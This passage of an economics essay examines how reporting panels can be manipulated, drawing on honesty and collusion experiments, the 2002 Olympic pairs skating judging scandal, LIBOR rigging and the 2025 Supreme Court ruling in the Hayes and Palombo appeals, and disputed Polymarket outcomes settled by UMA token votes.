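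A third of the flat-pay players were not consistently honest, which shows what may happen when people gain nothing by lying and lose little. If two thirds of senders always report what they know and the rest answer at random, each report is right five times out of six. With three senders, any one of them would be pivotal 28 percent of the time, so a shopkeeper on this panel would have a real reason to lie. With 21 senders, he would be pivotal only 0.05 percent of the time. So on a small panel, we can't count on the other senders being honest just because they have nothing to gain by lying.

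Small payments also make it hard to tell whether a dislike of lying would matter when much more is at stake. Suppose a shopkeeper would give up $1 to avoid telling a lie, however much he could gain by it, and that each sender's accuracy is 0.8. If a sale earns him $10, he will report honestly on a panel of 7 whose other members are honest. If it earns him $1,000, the panel must have 25 members, and if it earns him $1 million, it must have 55. The stakes rise 100,000-fold while the panel grows about eightfold, because his chance of being pivotal falls quickly as members are added. If this model is right, the small stakes in experiments are a less serious problem for majority rule than for a lone sender.

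Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, build a known cost of lying into the payoffs of an experiment that compares one sender with two whose interests conflict. Repeating the experiment with 3, 7 and 25 senders who all want a sale would show whether people notice how little their own reports matter.

### Short games and collusion

A mild dislike of lying will not stop senders from lying together, however large the panel is. Experiments could show how readily they would collude, but experimenters have mostly given advisers reasons to disagree. Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025), for instance, study advisers who compete in *Project selection with biased advice*. Lehmann treats resistance to collusion as an open question and proposes testing it by giving groups a task, a payment scheme and a chance to agree on their answers. Groups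 should collude for the higher reward if doing so is easy, but may find it simpler to answer honestly if colluding is hard enough.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that collusion can arise quickly and without conversation. A typical game lasted five minutes. Under the second payment rule, 32 percent of players started out honest, but fewer than 4 percent of games ended with everyone honest. Nearly all the honest players who changed their strategy switched to always claiming gummy bears. The scheme would have looked much more successful if the game had lasted only one round. Under majority rule without payments, a false answer benefits only senders who want the decision it leads to, so the same drift need not occur. But three shopkeepers who see one another's past reports could learn to call everything good in much the same way.

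## Records of real reporting panels: skating judges, LIBOR banks and token voters

Skating judges, bankers and people who vote on the outcomes of bets may deal with one another for years, and one decision can be worth a gold medal or millions of dollars. Outsiders can seldom check whether their reports are true.

### A gold medal by five votes to four

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, nine judges ranked the skaters in the pairs competition, and majority rule decided who placed above whom. In the final round, five judges preferred the Russian pair, Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze, and four preferred the Canadians, Jamie Salé and David Pelletier, so any one of the five could have reversed the result by switching.

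The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, told officials afterwards that the head of the French skating federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in return for the Russian judge's support for the French couple in the ice dance. She later withdrew this account and said she had voted for the better pair, and the head of the federation denied any deal. The International Skating Union suspended both for three years. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a second set of gold medals.

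Under the alleged deal, the French gained nothing from the pairs result itself, and their reward would have come in a different event. Arieli and colleagues' theorem on coalitions does not cover members who compensate one another, as they would in a trade across two events.

To see how much such a trade can help, suppose two pairs are so evenly matched that an honest judge is equally likely to prefer either. With nine honest judges, each pair wins half of the time. If one of the nine always favours the pair from his own country, that pair wins 64 percent of the time, and if he recruits a colleague, 77 percent. If the pair is weaker, so that an honest judge has only a one in five chance of preferring it, it wins 2 percent of the time with nine honest judges, 6 percent with one judge who always favours it and 15 percent with two. The colleague gives up nothing he cares about and receives the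 same help when his own country's skaters compete.

### Biased judges in two sports

A single five-to-four vote cannot show whether judges regularly trade votes. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, looked for vote trading by comparing marks from many figure skating and ski jumping competitions. Both sports use panels of judges from different countries, and in both, judges favour their compatriots.

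An earlier version of *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* reports that ski-jumping judges compensate for a colleague's national bias by giving lower scores to that colleague's compatriots. Skating judges appear to do the opposite, trading votes and judging in blocs.

The way the sports choose their judges may explain this. Ski jumping selects its Olympic judges centrally, and biased judges are less likely to be chosen. In skating, the national federations chose the judges, and biased judges were more likely to go to the Olympics. A skating judge who favoured his compatriots was therefore serving the federation that controlled his career. In the terms of the earlier models, he was biased because the federation selected him for his bias.

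Zitzewitz also concludes that both sports, especially skating, disregard extreme marks too aggressively, which wastes information and may make vote trading easier. One plausible reason is that under majority rule a judge can deliver a promised vote by placing one pair slightly above another, which looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Under an average, a judge who wants to do a colleague a large favour has to give a conspicuously high mark. Majority rule ignores the size of the gap between two pairs, so it protects against a lone exaggerator but also makes a small, deniable favour worth as much as a large one.

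### Secret marks

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union concealed which judge had given which mark. It also had a computer choose at random which judges' marks would count. A judge who had sold his vote could no longer prove that he had delivered it, and the computer might ignore the mark the buyer had paid for. From 2004 the union replaced rankings with points. Judges now grade each jump, spin and other part of the performance, and the system drops the highest and lowest grades and averages the rest.

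But secrecy also protects a judge who favours his compatriots, even if he has made no deal with other judges. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when the judges' identities were public, with later ones, including 23 from 2002 to 2004. He found that favouritism towards skaters from the judges' own countries was greater in the later competitions.

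Once the marks were anonymous, he could not see how any particular judge had scored, so he could only compare the scores of skaters who had a compatriot on the panel with those of skaters who did not. That difference combines the compatriot's own bias with any votes the compatriot obtained from colleagues, so it could grow even if secrecy had made trades rarer. The union also changed several other rules at about the same time, which makes it hard to blame secrecy alone for any increase. An average advantage for skaters with a compatriot on the panel is also not enough to identify which medals an honest panel would have awarded differently.

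Zitzewitz recommended that skating resume publishing each judge's scores so that outsiders could check them for bias. John Emerson, a statistician at Yale, suggested having an outside committee review them. During the 2014 Olympics, amid new allegations of vote trading, Zitzewitz still presented ski jumping as the better model in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014). The union voted to end anonymous judging in 2016.

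### How far one bank could move LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what banks paid to borrow from one another. Leggatt (2025), in the UK Supreme Court judgment *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, describes how it was set. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. The dollar, sterling and yen panels each had 16 banks. The firm that calculated the rate dropped the highest four and lowest four figures and averaged the remaining eight.

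The banks had a large stake in the answer. By 2012, contracts worth more than $300 trillion used LIBOR, including many derivatives in which one side paid a fixed interest rate and the other paid LIBOR. A bank wanted that day's LIBOR to be high if it was due to receive the rate and low if it was due to pay it.

Suppose the 16 honest figures run from 4.25 to 4.40 percent in steps of 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. The middle eight average 4.325 percent. If the lowest bank submits 5 percent instead, its figure falls in the top four and does not count. But every other bank moves down one place in the ranking, so the bank that was fifth from the bottom leaves the middle eight and the one that was thirteenth enters. The rate rises by one eighth of the gap between those two banks' figures, which is one basis point here.

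A single bank can never raise the rate by more than this, and a bank whose honest figure is already among the top four cannot raise it at all. If each of the 16 banks is equally likely to be the one that wants a higher rate, that bank can add about half a basis point on average.

The next table shows what happens if several of the lowest banks all submit 5 percent. The last column gives the gain to a trader who is due to receive one month's interest at LIBOR on $15 billion.

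| Banks that submit 5 percent | Published rate | Increase in basis points | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.325% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.335% | 1 | $125,000 |
| 2 | 4.345% | 2 | $250,000 |
| 4 | 4.365% | 4 | $500,000 |
| 5 | 4.449% | 12 | $1.5 million |
| 8 | 4.693% | 37 | $4.6 million |
| 12 | 5.000% | 67.5 | $8.4 million |

Four or fewer misreporting banks can only change which honest figures are averaged. With a fifth, one false figure enters the average, and the banks can raise the rate as far as they are willing to risk. Twelve banks control the rate completely. A submission of 5 percent would have attracted attention, so only the first few rows are realistic.

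EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro, had as many as 48 banks on its panel and dropped the top and bottom 15 percent of their submissions. That left about 34 to average, so each had roughly a quarter of the weight it would have had in LIBOR.

### What the bankers did

Leggatt recounts that in November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, wrote to the employee in London who submitted the bank's dollar figures. Connolly said the traders would prefer a higher one-month LIBOR because they were due to receive it on about $15 billion. The submitter, who had planned to report 4.29 percent, reported 4.295 and wrote back, "we went in 295 for u".

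The figure landed among the middle eight, where the other seven were all 4.29, so the published rate was 4.29063 percent instead of 4.29. On $15 billion for one month, the difference comes to about $7,800, which Deutsche Bank's trading partners lost. This unilateral deviation was profitable because a single report could move LIBOR slightly, just as one could move the tax rate in the polling model.

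Regulators in the United States and Britain began to investigate such practices in about 2008. Besides requests within a bank, Leggatt describes collusion between employees of different banks, who could move the rate further by acting together. Traders also worked through brokers, some of whom were willing to help traders who paid them large commissions. Submitters relied on brokers for information about the market and sometimes for suggestions about what to submit, so a broker could influence several banks without any of them knowing of a plan. When a broker did this, the submitters' errors were related, even if each submitter sincerely reported what he had heard.

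During the financial crisis, some banks also reported lower borrowing costs than they faced, a practice known as "lowballing", because they feared that a high figure would make them look as if they were in trouble. A bank with this motive benefits from its own low submission, whether or not LIBOR changes. Being one of 16 banks therefore does nothing to reduce the temptation, and the banks do not need to agree on anything. If every bank reports 10 basis points too little, LIBOR is 10 basis points too low, even though the highest and lowest submissions are dropped.

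Most of the evidence for trading requests comes from messages like Connolly's. The submissions alone would not have exposed the requests, because 4.295 is unremarkable next to 4.29 and whether a bank wanted a higher or lower rate changed from day to day with its trading positions. If two submitters had agreed on their figures in conversation, the figures would have looked just as ordinary. The known cases therefore give a minimum for how often this happened, but they cannot be used to estimate the total.

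### What the Supreme Court decided in 2025

The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud in Britain, brought cases against 20 people between 2013 and 2019. Two pleaded guilty, and juries convicted seven and acquitted 11. Those acquitted included all six brokers accused of conspiring with Tom Hayes, a trader at UBS and later Citigroup. Hayes received 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, received four years for his part in attempts to influence EURIBOR.

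In July 2025, the Supreme Court quashed both convictions. The dispute was about what makes a submission false. A bank can usually borrow at slightly different rates from different lenders, so a submitter had to choose from a range. Hayes admitted asking for figures within that range that suited his trades, but denied asking anyone to submit a figure they did not believe. The trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a figure was not honest if the submitter took any account of the bank's commercial interests.

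The Supreme Court held that this was wrong. A submission was a statement of opinion, and whether the submitter really held that opinion was a question of fact for the jury. The judge had in effect stopped the jury from considering Hayes's defence. The directions at Palombo's trial were less open to criticism but contained the same basic error.

The court did not find the two men innocent, and Leggatt writes that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted each of them. The court also did not hold that any figure within the range was automatically honest, since a jury could still treat the trading motive as a sign that the submitter did not believe the figure. In its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025), the Serious Fraud Office accepts that five other people's convictions may be unsafe for the same reason, but considers a sixth person's guilty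 plea safe.

The judgment also shows how LIBOR differs from the models in the earlier sections, where a report is either true or false. Suppose each bank could sincerely have reported any rate within half a basis point of its best estimate. If all 16 had chosen the top of their ranges, LIBOR would have risen by half a basis point without any bank submitting a rate it disbelieved. That rise would have been worth about $62,500 to the Deutsche Bank traders, eight times what they gained from the submission of 4.295.

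The prosecutors had to rely on the common-law offence of conspiracy to defraud. The Financial Services Act 2012 has since made it a specific crime to make a false or misleading statement in the setting of a benchmark. The last LIBOR rates ended in 2024, but EURIBOR is still in use (LexisNexis 2025, *UKSC*). The main replacements for LIBOR are based on the prices of actual loans. Someone can still try to influence these rates, but they have to trade at a false price instead of just reporting one.

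### Voters who decide the outcomes of bets

Polymarket is a website where people bet on events such as elections and peace deals. For many of its markets, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA make the final decision on which bets have won.

Under Polymarket's rules, a person who proposes an outcome puts down a deposit, typically $750. If nobody objects, the proposal becomes final. Anyone who objects must put down an equal deposit. The first objection leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote. Before the vote, participants have a day or two to post evidence and arguments on UMA's Discord channels. UMA holders who have staked their tokens, or locked them up in the system, then vote for about 48 hours. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens staked, so a holder can't gain voting power by splitting tokens among false identities but can gain it by buying more tokens.

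UMA's voting system, described in *DVM 2.0*, settles a vote only if at least 5 million tokens take part and 65 percent of all staked tokens support the same answer. Otherwise, the vote goes to another round.

UMA also pays voters for agreeing with the majority. A voter who votes incorrectly or misses a vote loses 0.1 percent of his stake, which the system divides among those who voted correctly. UMA explains that "the correct vote is determined by majority consensus". A voter who tells the truth against a false majority therefore loses stake, as in the schemes that Buterin's conditional bribe exploits.

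The penalty is small compared with what a voter may gain from the result. A holder with $1 million staked loses $1,000 by voting against the majority. If he also has a bet that would pay $100,000 if the false answer won, voting for that answer is worthwhile once his vote has slightly more than a 1 percent chance of changing the outcome.

UMA's voters submit their choices in hidden form and reveal them later. This stops them from copying one another's votes, but they can still announce their intentions beforehand on Discord, although UMA says in a guide for voters that the method means "no collusion". The revealed votes are public, so partners in a deal can also check whether everybody kept to it. The skating union tried to prevent such checks among its judges.

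Most bets never reach this stage. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counts formal objections in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or about one in 320. Many objections also have an innocent explanation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54 percent ended in the answer "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an outcome before the question could be settled.

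### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025, people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "Yes" as the answer, although no agreement had been reached. Others objected, and the question went to a vote, in which token holders approved the false answer. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* reports that the market's estimate of the chance of "Yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent between March 24 and 25.

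Many users blamed a "whale", a holder of a very large number of tokens. In a widely repeated social media post, a security researcher estimated that a single party had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about a quarter of the vote. If so, other holders with at least 40 percent of the staked tokens must have voted the same way to reach the 65 percent threshold.

Those holders could have been part of a plan, read the rules of the bet differently, or expected the whale to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on such markets, suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early on, and cites a case on Polymarket. All these explanations produce the same votes, so the public voting record does not show which is right.

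Polymarket acknowledged that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but refused to refund the users who lost (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). It also called the episode unprecedented (CoinGlass, *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution*).

Voting power remained concentrated. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6 percent of the votes, and the 13 largest controlled more than 65 percent. Although thousands of people could vote, the holders of about 13 wallets could decide the result by colluding.

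### Voters with bets of their own

Polymarket's website describes UMA holders as impartial. Barron's (2026) randomly sampled 50 predictions that UMA votes had settled over four months and searched public blockchain records for the voters' own bets. In 36 of the 50, some voters had active bets on the question they were deciding, and in every case they voted for the answer that would pay them.

This is strong evidence that many senders have a stake, but weaker evidence that they lie. Someone who sincerely believes the answer is "No" has good reason both to bet on "No" and to vote for it. To distinguish lying from sincere belief, one would need to look at cases where the true answer was beyond dispute and check whether voters who had bet against it still voted for their bets.

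A wrong result can also be worth more than the votes needed to produce it. Liu and colleagues compared the money in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the tokens staked at the time. In 24 of them, the possible gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote. They count all the money in a market as the possible gain, which is probably too high, since an attacker could seldom buy up the whole winning side cheaply. But an attacker keeps the tokens after voting. UMA has no independent check that would take away a majority's stake for a false vote, so the attacker's main loss would be any fall in the token's price. *SoK* points out that a lower price would also make the next attack cheaper.

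### Disputes over what the question means

In the larger disputes that followed, the facts were often clear but the wording was ambiguous. More than $200 million went into a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which only some bettors considered a suit. Wen, Zhou and Huang recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) that the voters settled on "No" and that a co-founder of UMA rejected accusations of manipulation.

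In 2026, Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company with large Bitcoin holdings, would sell any Bitcoin by May 31. On June 1, the company disclosed that it had sold some between May 26 and May 31. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that Polymarket added a note saying confirmation after the deadline did not count. UMA holders voted "No" in the dispute, which involved about $79 million. Two traders sued Polymarket over the result, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026). Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) describes a market on peace with Iran that stalled in June because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". By early December, a market about Bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's inventor had gone to final review after objections to two proposals to resolve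 it as "Yes".

The proofs assume that a true state exists apart from the reports. That is doubtful in these cases, and the majority's answer is closer to a ruling than to evidence. This makes it hard to say what an honest voter would have reported, or to accuse anyone of misreporting.

Wen and colleagues compared UMA's answers to 259 disputed questions with those of five AI models from 2024 and 2025, which could search the web for information from before each vote ended. The best model agreed with UMA in 232 cases and the weakest in 185. This agreement suggests that most votes were reasonable, but the models could read the same arguments as the voters and share their mistakes. The comparison also does not show which side was wrong in the 27 cases where the best model disagreed.

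### Changes to the rules

Polymarket used to refund losing bettors occasionally when a vote went against its intentions. According to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*, refunds have become less common and the company now relies mainly on clarifications, which are notes like the one in the Strategy dispute. In the suit market, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, most UMA voters already agreed on "No", but many people on social media disagreed, and the company issued a note supporting the voters.

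A clarification from the company can stop a whale from rallying other voters behind a false answer, because it gives them a different answer to agree on. But voters who are paid for siding with the majority then have a reason to follow the company whatever they think, so an observer learns little from their agreement beyond what the company has already said. The company therefore moves closer to being the single decision maker that the vote was supposed to replace.

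In August 2025, UMA's voters also approved a change that let only listed addresses propose outcomes for Polymarket's markets. This should reduce premature proposals but does not make votes less concentrated. Another proposal, which Goverland publishes, would cut the general reward for staking from about 26 to 23 percent a year and make further cuts later. It would reverse the cut if the number of active voters fell by more than 20 percent, since lower pay could leave a smaller panel that is easier to control.

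Liu and colleagues propose a more thorough fix. Voters would still settle routine disputes, but anyone who believed a vote was wrong could put down a deposit and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agreed, the voters responsible would lose their stakes, which would compensate the people they had harmed. The system would accept a market only if enough stake backed it to make a false result unprofitable.

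In simulations with past Polymarket disputes, Liu and colleagues find that rewards of about $120 or less would attract enough voters in 99 percent of the markets with enough stake behind them, if checking the facts costs each voter $1 on average. At $4 per voter, the figure is about $480, still less than one forfeited deposit of $750. They limit their guarantee to questions with a definite answer, because the reviewer has to check the vote against the facts. The guarantee would cover the question about the minerals deal but not the one about the suit.
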